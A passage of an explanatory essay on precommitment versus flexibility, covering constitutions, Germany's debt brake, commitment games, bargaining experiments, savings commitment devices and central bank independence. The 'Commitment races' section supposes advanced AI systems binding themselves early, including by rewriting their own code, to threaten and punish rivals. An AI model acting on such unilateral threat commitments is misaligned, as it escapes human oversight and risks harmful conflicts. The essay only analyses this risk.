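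His doubt matters for the economic models, which take the planner's aims as the standard of success. A saver who locks up her money overrules a later self she expects to be mistaken by her own standards. But if constitutions bind other people, the later majority may want something different, and the models give no reason why the earlier majority's wishes should count for more. Buchanan and Tullock avoid this difficulty by assuming everyone agrees to the constitution at the start, but those born later never had the chance to agree.

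### How long constitutions last

Jefferson's 19 years is close to the typical lifespan of a national constitution. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied 935 constitutional systems since 1789, using the statistical methods medical researchers use to estimate how long patients survive. They estimated that half of all constitutions end by about age 19 and only about a fifth reach 50. A constant risk of ending of about 3.6 percent a year would produce the same median.

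Elkins and his co-authors found that constitutions tend to last longer if they are more detailed, if more groups took part in writing them and, up to a point, if they are easier to amend. The last finding is weaker evidence for flexibility than it seems, because it partly reflects how they define the end of a constitution. They treat a change as an amendment if reformers claim to follow the existing procedure, and as a replacement if they do not. The same reform may therefore count as an amendment in a country with an easy procedure and as a replacement in a country where reformers had to bypass a difficult one. A constitution can also survive because parliament keeps changing its contents, which does not help a planner who wants one particular clause to last.

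It is also unclear whether a harder procedure leads to fewer amendments. In *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment* (1994), Donald Lutz examined the constitutions of the American states and of 32 countries. He scored each country's procedure by adding points for every hurdle an amendment must clear. Countries with higher scores generally amended their constitutions less often, as did countries with shorter constitutions. But some countries were far from this pattern, as four of his cases show.

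| Country | Difficulty score | Amendments per year |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1.60 | 2.91 |
| Japan | 3.10 | 0 |
| Switzerland | 4.75 | 0.78 |
| United States | 5.10 | 0.13 |

The Swiss procedure was nearly as hard as the American one, yet Switzerland amended its constitution six times as often. Japan had never amended its constitution, although its procedure was easier than either.

Ginsburg and Melton argued in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2015) that the explanation is amendment culture, meaning a country's shared attitudes about whether amending a constitution is normal. They measured this culture by the rate at which a country had amended its previous constitution, which predicted amendments better than the formal procedure did. The measure could also reflect other lasting features of a country, such as how well its parties cooperate, so the result doesn't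 prove that attitudes are the cause. Still, it suggests that raising the required majority from 60 to 67 percent may not make amendments rarer. It also makes the earlier finding about endurance harder to apply, since a country may not be able to make its constitution more flexible just by rewriting the amendment procedure.

### Germany's debt brake

Germany put a limit on government borrowing into its constitution in 2009. The "debt brake" restricted the federal government's deficit, adjusted for the business cycle, to 0.35 percent of GDP and allowed the states none. An escape clause lets parliament suspend the limit in an emergency, as it did during the pandemic. Changing the rule requires a two-thirds vote in both chambers, the Bundestag and the Bundesrat.

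In November 2023 the Constitutional Court enforced the limit by stopping the government from moving €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund. A year later the governing coalition collapsed in a dispute over the budget. Critics considered the limit tighter than necessary, including Schnitzer (2026), who chairs the council of economists that advises the German government, in *Lektionen für die Reform der Schuldenbremse*.

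The change came in March 2025, after a general election but before the new Bundestag first met. The conservatives, Social Democrats and Greens held more than two thirds of the seats in the old parliament. They would have only 413 of 630 in the new one, seven short of two thirds, so they had the old parliament vote on the amendment. The Swedish procedure would have prevented this, because it requires an amendment to pass a second vote after the election.

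*Reform der Schuldenbremse* (Dullien, 2026) lists the main terms. The states together may now also borrow 0.35 percent of GDP. A special fund can borrow €500 billion over 12 years for infrastructure and climate projects. The government may borrow without limit for defence spending above 1 percent of GDP.

Because this last exemption has no ceiling, a simple majority can now decide how much to borrow for defence. On 27 November 2026, the Bundestag passed the 2027 budget with 316 votes, according to *Bundestag beschließt Haushalt* (2026), a corrected news agency report. *2027年预算案在德国联邦议院过关 多数民众反对* (Bao, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, puts total borrowing at €210.4 billion, second only to 2021, and defence spending at €150.9 billion, including aid to Ukraine. For 2028 to 2030, the government plans structural borrowing of 3.7 to 3.9 percent of GDP (Bundesbank, *Public finances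 Monthly Report*, May 2026), more than ten times the regular limit.

One can see this as entrenchment working well. The threat from Russia had grown since 2009, and parties that usually oppose each other agreed that defence was worth the debt. One can also see it as the large parties giving in to a shared temptation, which a supermajority requirement cannot prevent. The Bundesbank's *Public finances Monthly Report* (August 2026) partly supports both views. The Bundesbank considers a temporary rise in borrowing for defence and infrastructure reasonable, given Germany's relatively low debt. But it finds that the special loans also close gaps in the ordinary budget and pay for other measures. A court can check whether money went to the army, but it is much harder to check whether the loans replaced money the government would have spent on the army anyway, freeing it for something else.

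The amendment may prove hard to reverse. The Bundesbank expects the debt ratio to rise from 63.5 percent of GDP in 2025 to roughly 70 percent in 2028, and wants to phase out the defence exemption from 2030. Without reform, debt could reach almost 90 percent by 2040, according to its *Outlook for public finances based on the three-stage approach*. The governing parties had agreed to pass a reform by the end of 2025 (Schuster-Johnson and Sigl-Glöckner, *Eine Agenda für die Expertenkommission zur Schuldenbremse*, 2025). But in July 2026 the commission preparing it reportedly could not agree and planned to give the finance minister three separate proposals (ntv, *Kommission zur Reform der Schuldenbremse kann sich offenbar nicht einigen*, 2026). The governing parties were also divided, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Es hakt gewaltig bei der Reform der Schuldenbremse* (2026).

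A reform would probably need votes from the Greens, who have their own aims. Their leader wants defence spending back under the limit in the long run, as *Brantner will Verteidigungsausgaben wieder unter Schuldenbremse* (2026) reports, and the Grüne Bundestagsfraktion's *Schuldenbremsenreformkommission droht zu scheitern* (2026) calls for permanent funding for infrastructure. Even with the Greens, the governing parties would be seven votes short, so they would also need support from the far-right AfD or the Left.

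The two-thirds requirement now protects a loose limit instead of a strict one. An expiry date could have prevented this. The European Union's exemption for defence allows extra deficits of at most 1.5 percent of GDP a year, and only from 2025 to 2028. A German exemption on similar terms would have met the immediate need. When it expired, its supporters would have needed another two-thirds vote to renew it, rather than its opponents needing one to repeal it.

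## Does it pay to commit first? Timing against rivals who react

Germany's large parties hurried to amend the debt brake because they were about to lose the votes they needed. A planner may also hurry because somebody else is about to commit first. The widget firm could safely wait a year to learn the price because no rival would react to the delay. With a rival, waiting still brings information, but it may also give the rival time to commit first.

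### Throwing out the steering wheel

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the one who goes straight gains 1 and the one who swerves loses 1. If both swerve, both get 0, and if both go straight, each loses 10. A driver who throws her steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve. If the other driver sees this in time, he will swerve, because losing 1 is better than losing 10. She wins because she gave up the option to swerve.

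Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) made this idea central to the theory of bargaining. In one example, the seller knows that a house is worth $20,000 to the buyer. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, so the seller can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

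The bet works only if the seller knows about it. Otherwise the buyer has given up his flexibility for nothing. Even then, the seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. The third party should accept, because he wins nothing if the seller gives in and sells for $16,000. Schelling suggests that the buyer could prevent this by betting with so many people that the seller could not afford to negotiate with them all.

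If anyone could make a binding final offer, the first to make one would win. But if the two sides bargain by letter, each may sign a final offer before the other's arrives, and then there is no sale. The same risk arises in Chicken when a driver is deciding whether to throw out her steering wheel and there is a chance x that the other driver has already thrown out his unseen. If he has not, he will see her do it and swerve. She gets 1 if only he swerves and −10 if they crash, so throwing out her wheel gives her 1 − 11x on average. If she keeps it and swerves, she gets −x on average, assuming he also swerves when neither is bound. She should therefore bind herself only if x is below 10 percent. Schelling notes that being out of reach can help, because a commitment cannot deter someone who cannot receive it.

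### A firm that can lead or wait

Spencer and Brander (1992), in *Pre-commitment and flexibility*, studied a milder form of this problem, in which a firm can fix its output before it knows demand or wait until it does. Ruble (2016), in *The scaling up of capacity in duopoly under uncertainty*, explains that they compared a firm's expected profit from leading with its expected profit when both firms choose later. With linear demand, leading is better as long as demand is not too uncertain.

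Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price, after costs, of 12 + u minus their total output. The demand shock u averages zero and has variance σ². A leader chooses its output q before anyone knows u. The other firm sees both q and u, and its best response is to produce (12 + u − q)/2. The leader's expected profit is q(12 − q)/2, which reaches its maximum of 18 at q = 6. If both firms wait to learn u, each produces (12 + u)/3 and expects a profit of 16 + σ²/9. Variance raises this profit because firms that know demand can produce more when it is high and less when it is low.

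If σ² is below 18, a firm does better by leading than if both firms wait. If average demand is a instead of 12, the threshold is a²/8, so leading is better when the standard deviation is less than about 35 percent of a.

That comparison assumes the rival will wait. If the rival can commit too, four cases are possible. The table gives a firm's expected profit in each.

| Variance of demand | Both commit | It commits, rival waits | It waits, rival commits | Both wait |
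|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 16 | 18 | 11.3 | 17 |
| 24 | 16 | 18 | 15 | 18.7 |
| 32 | 16 | 18 | 17 | 19.6 |

At a variance of 9, each firm does better by committing, whatever its rival does, but both would earn more if both waited. At 24, each firm should do what it expects its rival to do. Above 28, each should wait, whatever its rival does.

Dewit and Leahy (2006), in *Investment timing under uncertainty in oligopoly*, find the same pattern for investments that take time to complete. Firms choose when to start and set the size only after seeing when their rival starts, so either both invest early or both wait. Dewit and Leahy call such early investment defensive and give the example of the chemical firm Kerr-McGee, which announced its own expansion before Du Pont had finished building, forcing Du Pont to revise its plans. When a firm can fix the size of its investment immediately, one firm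 may lead and the other follow, because the follower can no longer make the leader cut back.

A leader that earns more than its follower may still have been wrong to commit. At a variance of 24, the leader expects to earn 18 and the follower 15, but the leader would have expected 18.7 if both had waited. The follower can also earn more than the leader. Liu (2005), in *Stackelberg leadership with demand uncertainty*, finds that the leader keeps its advantage only when demand turns out to be in an intermediate range. In the example, the follower earns more if the shock is above 6, because it can expand, or below −6, because it can stay out of the market while the leader sells at a loss. *Flexibility in a Stackelberg leadership with differentiated goods*, by Ferreira, Ferreira and colleagues, finds that when the two products differ enough, even a little uncertainty can give the follower the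 advantage.

The firm may be able to combine commitment with waiting. Ruble describes a result of Giovanni Maggi's in which the leader can fix part of its capacity early and add more later. Suppose the shock is +5 or −5 with equal chances, a variance of 25. The firm's expected profit is 18 if it commits fully and 18.8 if it waits, but 19.1 if it commits to only 3.5 units, the amount a leader would choose if it knew demand would be low. It then has a leader's advantage when demand is low and can still expand as if it had waited when demand is high. This approach fails only if low demand would leave nothing worth producing.

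Greater uncertainty can strengthen the case for commitment. Cong and Zhou (2019), in *Inflexible Repositioning*, model two firms that choose positions in a market and may later move. When demand is uncertain enough, one firm commits to staying put and the other remains flexible. Commitment then becomes more valuable relative to flexibility as uncertainty grows, and one firm's commitment can benefit its flexible rival too.

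### When the other side cannot see clearly

So far the follower has seen exactly what the leader did. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argues that the first mover's advantage disappears if there is even a slight chance of error in what the follower sees. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this with a simple game in which the leader either expands or holds back, and the follower either yields or resists. The table gives the players' payoffs in German marks, with the leader's first.

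| | Follower yields | Follower resists |
|---|---|---|
| Leader expands | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader holds back | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the follower sees the leader's choice, the leader expands, the follower yields, and the leader gets 4.80. If the follower can't see it, the leader does better by holding back, whatever the follower does. The follower therefore resists, and the leader gets only 3.20.

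Now suppose the follower's report of the leader's move is wrong 1 percent of the time. If she were certain that the leader would expand, she would dismiss a report of holding back as an error and yield anyway. But then the leader could hold back and earn 6.40, so she cannot be certain that he will expand. In the only equilibrium where neither player randomises, the leader holds back and the follower resists, as if she saw nothing.

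van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that there is no good reason to exclude randomising. In this game, there is an equilibrium in which the leader expands 99 percent of the time. The follower always yields when the report is that he expanded, and yields about half the time when the report is that he held back. Such a report is then as likely to be false as true, which leaves her indifferent between yielding and resisting. The leader expects 4.78, almost as much as with perfect reports. Even if 10 percent of reports are wrong, he expects 4.60.

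The experiment supports van Damme and Hurkens. With 1 percent noise, 19 of 20 leaders expanded in the fifth and last round. With 10 percent noise, only 3 of 11 leaders expanded in the first round of a longer session, but 9 of 11 did in each of the last three rounds. Followers mostly treated the reports as accurate, and leaders learned to rely on this.

If the follower must pay even a little to observe the leader's move, the same problem arises as with noise. A follower who is sure what the leader has done will not pay to check, which leaves the leader free to do something else. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that this removes the value of commitment in many standard games, but that the value returns if players are not perfectly rational. So commitment may help more against an opponent who believes what she sees than against one who infers what the leader must have done.

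### When both sides try to commit

Schelling's crossed letters end in a stalemate because neither writer knows what the other has signed. In 1982 Vincent Crawford showed that bargaining can also break down when each side can back out of its commitment but only that side knows how much it would lose by doing so. According to Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011), Crawford found that every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement when high losses are unlikely.

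*Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* recounts Ellingsen and Miettinen's 2008 finding that when commitments sometimes fail, both sides may be unable to avoid making aggressive, incompatible ones. Suppose two people are dividing a sum of 1, and each can try to commit to taking all of it. An attempt succeeds 80 percent of the time. If both succeed, neither gets anything. If only one succeeds, that person gets everything, and if neither does, they split it equally.

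Trying to commit is worthwhile even when the other side is trying too, because their attempt may fail. Someone who expects the other to try gets 0.18 on average by trying and 0.10 by not trying. If the other does not try, the averages are 0.90 and 0.50. So both try, and 64 percent of the time they both end up with nothing. If attempts never failed, someone sure that the other would try would gain nothing by trying too, and she would give way if trying had even a small cost.

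If attempts succeed only 10 percent of the time, both still try, but they clash only 1 percent of the time and each has an expected payoff of 0.495. In *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, Tatur proves more generally that as commitments become very weak, the outcome approaches a version of the Nash bargaining solution. The basic Nash solution is the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains.

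People may be less aggressive than the players in these models. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs divide 12 euros. One person made an offer, and the other accepted or rejected it. When only the second person could commit in advance to a minimum, theory predicted that she would demand 10 euros, but most people asked for about half. When both could commit at once, demands clustered even more closely around an equal split. In late rounds, pairs lost almost no money to disagreement in either version, whereas without commitments people often rejected low offers. But this experiment had an obvious fair division, which many disputes lack.

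### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that the advantage of moving first can lead agents to bind themselves before they have thought enough. His argument concerns agents that judge an act only by its expected consequences and do not care how the situation arose. Such an agent will threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and will give in to a credible threat unless its reputation is at stake. It therefore gains by committing before it learns of anyone else's commitments. As a group, these agents would do better to learn more before committing, as would the two firms facing a demand variance of 9.

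Whether an agent commits "first" depends on how much it has learned about the others' commitments when it makes its own, not necessarily on clock time. An agent that becomes updateless makes many commitments at once, because its policy covers every situation. No real agent can work out all the implications of a policy beforehand, so it has to decide how long to think before adopting it. If others can predict its reasoning and act on their predictions, it cannot bluff, and if it thinks further, it may discover another agent's commitment and give in to it.

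Kokotajlo fears that two advanced AI systems might each resolve to punish bullying but define it differently. The first might count any demand for more than its Nash solution share as bullying. The second might use the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both sides the same fraction of the most they could get. Suppose they have 100 units to divide and the first has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives each 50, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first 33 and the second 67. If each insists on the share its own standard gives it, they demand 117 in total, and each considers the other the bully.

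One objection is that commitments require sacrifices and are hard to make, which may be why people seldom carry out devastating threats. Kokotajlo replies that an AI system might bind itself simply by changing its code, and that it might be harder to retaliate against than a person. Another objection is that agents this capable would see the danger. He agrees that they would weigh it, but expects them to commit sooner than they otherwise should because committing early gives them an advantage.

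Poor visibility gives more reason to doubt that committing first pays, because an agent gains little from a commitment that others cannot see. But a race to commit is still dangerous, because drivers can crash if they wrongly expect to be seen. Being able to revise a commitment also gives only limited protection. In the bargaining example, the agents usually clashed even when 20 percent of commitments failed, and clashes became rare only when most commitments failed.

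Kokotajlo says he holds his claims weakly and is not certain that the problem is big. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he couldn't commit himself.

### Conditional commitments and a compulsory delay

A driver could avoid the worst outcome in Chicken by committing to go straight unless the other driver has committed first. In more complicated disputes, she would have to anticipate every commitment that might conflict with hers and define what counts as committing first.

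The proposed Boomerang protocol gives the parties time to discover such conflicts. They register their commitments in a shared system that timestamps each one, and no commitment binds until a fixed period has passed. Before the period ends, each party submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment, and it reveals that decision afterwards. Only the party that registered later may make its decision depend on the other's.

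Suppose that both drivers register a commitment to go straight, the second driver one second after the first, and that a driver who withdraws the commitment will swerve. The table gives the second driver's payoffs.

| Second driver's decision | First driver keeps | First driver withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | −10 | 1 |
| Withdraw | −1 | 0 |
| Withdraw only if the first driver keeps | −1 | 1 |

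The conditional decision is at least as good as the others in both cases. If the first driver expects it, she will keep her commitment and win, and nobody crashes. A further rule lets the earlier party make its decision depend on a later offer, if both agree. If swerving would also damage the second driver's car, he could propose that both stop and that he publicly concede and pay the first driver less than the damage would cost. Both would be better off than if he swerved.

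Sealing the decisions prevents a new race between the drivers to prove that they will not back down. For the same reason, anyone who learns a decision early can cancel the commitment. But a driver could get around this by announcing her decision and paying a trusted intermediary to submit it for her. The second driver might also keep his commitment anyway, to gain a reputation for ruthlessness that would help him in later games.

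The protocol still rewards whoever registers first, so the parties still have one race at the start. It also depends on parties not binding themselves outside it, which the fastest at committing have the most reason to do. Like Buchanan and Tullock's voters, the parties are more likely to accept the rules before they know who will benefit.

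## How strong is the temptation, and how useful is the discretion? The evidence

A lone saver has no rival to race against, so whether she should bind herself depends on how strong her temptation will be compared with how much she will learn before she spends. The answer depends on the same comparison in models of central banks and budgets. Researchers have measured parts of it, but their results need careful reading because a missed savings goal or a burst of inflation can come from temptation, bad luck or a wrong forecast, and each calls for a different remedy.

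### Present bias in numbers

*A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* combines 86 studies of present bias. It estimates β at 0.94 when people choose between sums of money and 0.75 when they choose between other rewards. The second estimate is less certain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.64 to 0.86.

These differences greatly affect the best policy. In the savings example where needs are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5, the best floor restricts 18 percent of savers if β is 0.94 and 60 percent if it is 0.75. Across the confidence interval for non-monetary rewards, the share ranges from 38 to 79 percent. The higher estimate of β probably understates the temptation to spend, because somebody who takes $100 today instead of $105 next week may not spend it today.

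### Accounts that lock money away

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) tested whether people would accept a limit on access to their own savings. They worked with a rural bank in the Philippines and offered a new account to 710 randomly chosen clients. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, but the client could not withdraw anything until she reached a date or savings goal she had chosen. The bank made exceptions for emergencies such as illness or a death in the family, if the client brought a hospital bill or a death certificate, but nobody used these exceptions in the first six months.

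About 28 percent of the clients opened the account. After a year, average savings had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more in the group assigned to receive the offer than in a control group. That difference equaled 81 percent of clients' initial savings. The estimate is imprecise, and the gain over a third group, which the bank had only encouraged to save, was not statistically significant. Half of the new accounts never received a second deposit.

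The best evidence that temptation played a part comes from a survey taken before the account was offered. Some women were impatient when choosing between money now and money in a month, but patient when both dates were six months further away. These women were 16 percentage points more likely to open the account. A general dislike of waiting would not explain this pattern, and neither would bad luck. Among men, the same answers hardly predicted who opened an account.

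*When Commitment Fails* (John 2015) studied a stricter account, also in the Philippines. Clients promised regular deposits towards a goal and chose their own penalty, paid to charity, for falling three deposits behind. Of those offered the account, 27 percent took it, and the offer raised average bank savings by 585 pesos over about four months. Offering another group an account that only restricted withdrawals raised average savings by 148 pesos. This fits the theoretical case for a minimum level of saving.

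But 55 percent of the clients who took the stricter account defaulted. John checked whether bad luck could explain this. In her survey, emergencies of 17 kinds, including illness, job loss and flood damage, struck at a rate of about 0.028 a week. If every emergency had caused a default, 29 percent of clients on a 12-week plan would have defaulted, at times spread fairly evenly over the 12 weeks. Instead, 35 of the 63 defaulters never made a deposit after the first. If emergencies had been common enough to cause so many immediate failures, 99 percent of clients would have defaulted within six weeks, yet 45 percent finished their plans.

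So most defaulters had probably misjudged themselves when they signed. Four in five clients chose the smallest penalty allowed, roughly a day's wage, which seems to have been too small to change their behaviour. Clients whose answers showed that they were aware of their present bias were less likely to take the account, and less likely to default if they did. John's test does not show exactly what the others misjudged. She also finds some evidence that clients defaulted because they were too optimistic about their income or because they came into conflict with others in the household.

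### Why few people bind themselves

*Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026) cites a list of 14 studies that offered people commitments backed by penalties. On average, 22 percent accepted. In a voucher experiment described in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026), only 10 percent of one group gave up $1 to fix their choice in advance, and 14 percent of another gave up $1 to keep it open.

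One explanation is that discretion is worth more than it seems. *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?* (Laibson 2015) models a worker who has to spend an hour signing up for a retirement plan. Each day she delays costs her $5 in lost contributions from her employer. The hour costs her $20 on average, but some days are busier than others, and only she knows how busy she is. With a β of 0.7, she puts the task off too often. She could prevent this by setting a binding deadline for the first day, but that day might turn out to be a very busy one.

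The table gives the total expected cost for two ranges of daily cost, with every value in the range equally likely. The last column shows the cost a worker expects under freedom if she believes her β will be 0.85.

| Cost of the hour | Freedom without present bias | Freedom with β = 0.7 | Binding deadline | What she expects from freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 to $40 | $15.00 | $15.97 | $20.00 | $15.23 |
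| $15 to $25 | $20.00 | $23.07 | $20.00 | $20.72 |

Compared with ideal behaviour, procrastination costs her only about $1 in the first row, while the deadline would cost her $5. She is right to refuse the deadline even though she knows she will procrastinate. In the second row, her days hardly differ, so the deadline would save her about $3. But if she underestimates her own bias, she expects to save only 72 cents, and a small fee or a little paperwork will put her off. She may therefore refuse to commit because discretion is valuable or because she is overconfident, and take-up alone does not distinguish the two.

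DiTraglia and colleagues designed an experiment that helps distinguish them. Pawnshops in Mexico City lend for three months against gold, and borrowers may repay whenever they like. A borrower who hasn't repaid by the end loses the gold and anything she has already paid. The experiment divided about 4,500 borrowers into three groups. One group received the usual contract, a second had to make monthly payments with a 2 percent fee for lateness, and a third could choose between the two.

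Required payments cut the default rate by 7.7 percentage points, from about 44 percent, and borrowers' costs by 19 percent. Yet only 11 percent of borrowers who had a choice chose them. The group required to make payments and the group given a choice differ only in whether the other 89 percent had to make them, so dividing the gap in average costs between the two groups by 0.89 gives the average effect on people who would have refused. Required payments saved these people 192 pesos each on average, at least as much as they saved the average borrower. DiTraglia and colleagues also estimated the effect for borrowers with different characteristics and found an expected loss for only 1 percent of those who would have refused.

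For these borrowers, then, the freedom to pay at any time was worth little. Only a discount rate above 1,000 percent could justify their choice, and bad luck cannot explain it because borrowers were assigned to groups at random. Overconfidence may explain it, since borrowers on average put their chance of recovering the gold at 92 percent. But measures of overconfidence and present bias did not predict who chose the monthly payments, so the cause remains uncertain.

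The result does not hold for all borrowing. DiTraglia and colleagues describe studies of small business loans in which grace periods and the option to delay payments helped the businesses perform better. They also contrast their borrowers with American payday loan borrowers, who predicted their future borrowing almost correctly. A study by Allcott and others concluded that banning payday loans would probably not make those Americans better off.

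Many people live under restrictions that they would not buy. In *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, Laibson (2018) points out that employers and universities impose deadlines, attendance rules and progress reports but rarely advertise them. He suggests that people choose these organisations because earlier members did well there, without asking why. If so, commitment is more common than one would infer from the market for commitment devices.

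### Independent central banks and political pressure

The best-known evidence on central banks is a comparison by Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers, *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993). Between 1955 and 1988, inflation averaged about 3 percent in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks in their sample, and about 8 percent in New Zealand and Spain, which had the least independent. Growth was no lower or more variable in the countries with independent banks, although in Rogoff's model a conservative central banker stabilizes output less.

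The comparison cannot show that independence caused the low inflation, although it makes independence look like a benefit without a cost. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that where the financial industry strongly opposes inflation, it secures both an independent central bank and low inflation. In *Why Does Inflation Differ Across Countries?* (1997), Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron found that independence explained little once they accounted for other differences between countries. Countries also faced different shocks, so a simple correlation can't separate the effects of temptation from those of luck.

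Drechsel (2026), in *Political Pressure on the Fed*, follows one central bank over time. From presidents' daily schedules between 1933 and 2016, he collected more than 800 meetings and calls with Federal Reserve officials, including 160 for Richard Nixon and 6 for Bill Clinton. Contact alone doesn't prove pressure, since a president may want advice in a recession. Drechsel therefore relies on late 1971, when Nixon wanted lower interest rates before the 1972 election and Arthur Burns, the Fed's chairman, reportedly gave in. He uses a statistical model to find similar episodes, in which contact increases, interest rates fall and prices rise. He constrains the model so that political pressure is the main reason for the surge in contact in late 1971.

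Ten extra contacts in a quarter lower the interest rate by one percentage point at first and raise prices by about 4 percent after several years. Half of Nixon's pressure, kept up for six months, would raise prices by about 7 percent over a decade, adding roughly 0.7 percentage points to inflation each year. *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, put the price increase above 8 percent. Drechsel finds that political pressure doesn't raise output or employment, whereas an ordinary interest rate cut does raise output.

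Drechsel assumes that prices rise at first, but the size and persistence of the rise are findings, as is the lack of any gain in output. Barro and Gordon's model also predicts higher prices without a gain in output when people expect the inflation, and Drechsel finds that political pressure affects expected inflation much more than an ordinary rate cut does. He also tests whether other events of 1971, such as the end of fixed exchange rates, could explain his results, and finds that a general inflationary shock from that year raises prices only briefly. His study separates political pressure from bad luck better than the comparisons between countries do, though it still depends heavily on how historians interpret Nixon's motives. Adding Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s gives similar results.

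These findings also bear on the dispute over whether central bankers aim for more output than the economy can sustain. Even if they don't, as Blinder and King believed, pressure from a president can still create an inflation bias, which then varies with who holds office and how well the law protects the bank.

American law on this point is unsettled. In January 2025, Donald Trump said he would demand an immediate drop in interest rates (Drechsel, in a summary for EconoFact). He later tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a member of the Fed's board. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court blocked the dismissal by five votes to four (Almazora, 2026, *Supreme Court blocks Trump's bid to fire Fed Governor Lisa Cook*). She may stay in her post while the legal case continues (CBS News, *Supreme Court rejects Trump's attempt to fire Fed's Lisa Cook*). The court accepted that the Fed has a measure of independence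 that no other agency has, but did not define how much (Rugaber, 2026, *What the Supreme Court's ruling in the Cook case means*). On the same day, it strengthened the president's power to dismiss other senior officials (Tippett, *Federal Reserve independence secures an important, but not final, victory*).

Drechsel's estimates suggest that public pressure has an especially large effect on prices, because the effect is larger when he uses newspaper coverage to identify the episodes. The estimates do not show what this dispute will do to inflation, since his data end in 2016 and he measures pressure that succeeded in lowering interest rates.

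### The Federal Reserve's promise of 2020

In August 2020, the Fed adopted a new framework for a problem opposite to the one Barro and Gordon described. Inflation had mostly stayed below its 2 percent target since 2012, and interest rates were so close to zero that they could hardly fall further. A central bank in this position can still help the economy by promising to keep rates low even after the recovery. People then expect higher inflation, which makes borrowing more attractive now. But once the recovery comes, the bank is tempted to break its promise and raise rates early.

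The framework said that after a long period of low inflation, the Fed would aim for inflation moderately above 2 percent for some time. It also said the Fed would respond to "shortfalls" of employment from its maximum level instead of "deviations" in either direction. In September the Fed added a more specific promise to keep rates near zero until employment had reached its maximum and inflation had risen to 2 percent and was on track to exceed it moderately for some time.

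Both conditions had to hold, and the Fed had not planned for high inflation before employment recovered. In December 2020, the typical Fed official expected inflation of 1.8 percent in 2021. Actual inflation was more than 5 percent. In December 2021, the Fed announced that inflation had met its condition but that it would wait for employment. It first raised rates in March 2022, when consumer prices were almost 8 percent higher than a year before. At the end of 2021, inflation excluding food and energy was about 5 percent. At that rate, and with output at its potential, Taylor's original rule would have given an interest rate of 8.5 percent.

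In *The Inflation Surge of the 2020s* (2023), Gauti Eggertsson and Donald Kohn, a former vice chairman of the Fed, argue that the framework and the way the Fed carried it out contributed to the late response. The Fed had given up acting preemptively against inflation. It also wanted to finish winding down its bond purchases before raising rates, which added to the delay.

A wrong forecast also contributed. In June 2021, the typical official expected inflation to fall back to 2.1 percent in 2022, but it was almost 6 percent. A bank with full discretion and the same forecast might also have waited. By December 2021 the promise was clearly holding the Fed back, because employment was the only condition still unmet. It is difficult to say how much of the earlier delay came from the promise and how much from the forecast.

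Estimates of how much harm the delay did also vary. In *Bond Market Views of the Fed* (2024), Luigi Bocola and his co-authors infer from bond prices that investors came to expect a weaker response to inflation in 2020–22. In their model, this change accounts for about half of the rise in inflation. But bond prices do not show whether investors expected a weaker response because of the promise or because of the Fed's forecasts. In *What Caused the U.S. Pandemic-Era Inflation?* (2023), Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard attribute most of the early surge to energy prices, food prices and shortages. An earlier rise in interest rates could have done little about those.

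New Zealand is a rough comparison for the United States. In March 2020, its central bank promised to hold its interest rate for at least 12 months. That promise expired in March 2021, and the bank raised rates in October, five months before the Fed. Inflation still reached 7.3 percent. This is limited evidence, because New Zealand is one small economy that imports much of what it uses, but it suggests that a promise with an end date would not have spared the United States most of the inflation.

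The Fed could have dropped its promise at any time, and its statements said it was prepared to change course if risks emerged. By Stokey's definition it had discretion, but it kept the promise because it had given its word. So a clause that allows a change of course may provide little flexibility if using it would damage the decision-maker's reputation.

In August 2025, after a review scheduled every five years, the Fed dropped the plan to make up for low inflation and the word "shortfalls". Jerome Powell, its chairman, said there had been "nothing intentional or moderate" about the inflation that followed the 2020 framework. The Fed kept the 2 percent target. The new text is meant for a wider range of conditions, which gives the Fed more freedom but makes it harder to promise low rates in the next deep recession.

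### How often governments keep fiscal rules

More than 120 countries now have fiscal rules. According to International Monetary Fund figures reported by Advisor Perspectives in 2026, these countries have followed their rules only about 60 percent of the time over the past two decades. More than two thirds have revised their rules since the pandemic, but compliance has not improved.

These figures do not show how strongly governments are tempted. Suppose an unbiased government aims for a deficit half a percentage point below its limit, but unexpected events move the result up or down with a standard deviation of 2 points. It will comply 60 percent of the time. A heavily biased government with a loose limit could have the same record.

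Compliance before a crisis is more informative, because bad luck is a weaker excuse after years of growth. López-Villavicencio and Zoumenou (2024), in *Do Binding Fiscal Rules Enhance Fiscal Stability?*, report that only 11 of the 27 EU countries met the fiscal criterion in 2008, just before the financial crisis hit their budgets. Some countries, though, had inherited high debts. The paper also describes evidence that governments which miss a limit still tend to move towards it, so a rule can restrain borrowing even when governments often break it.

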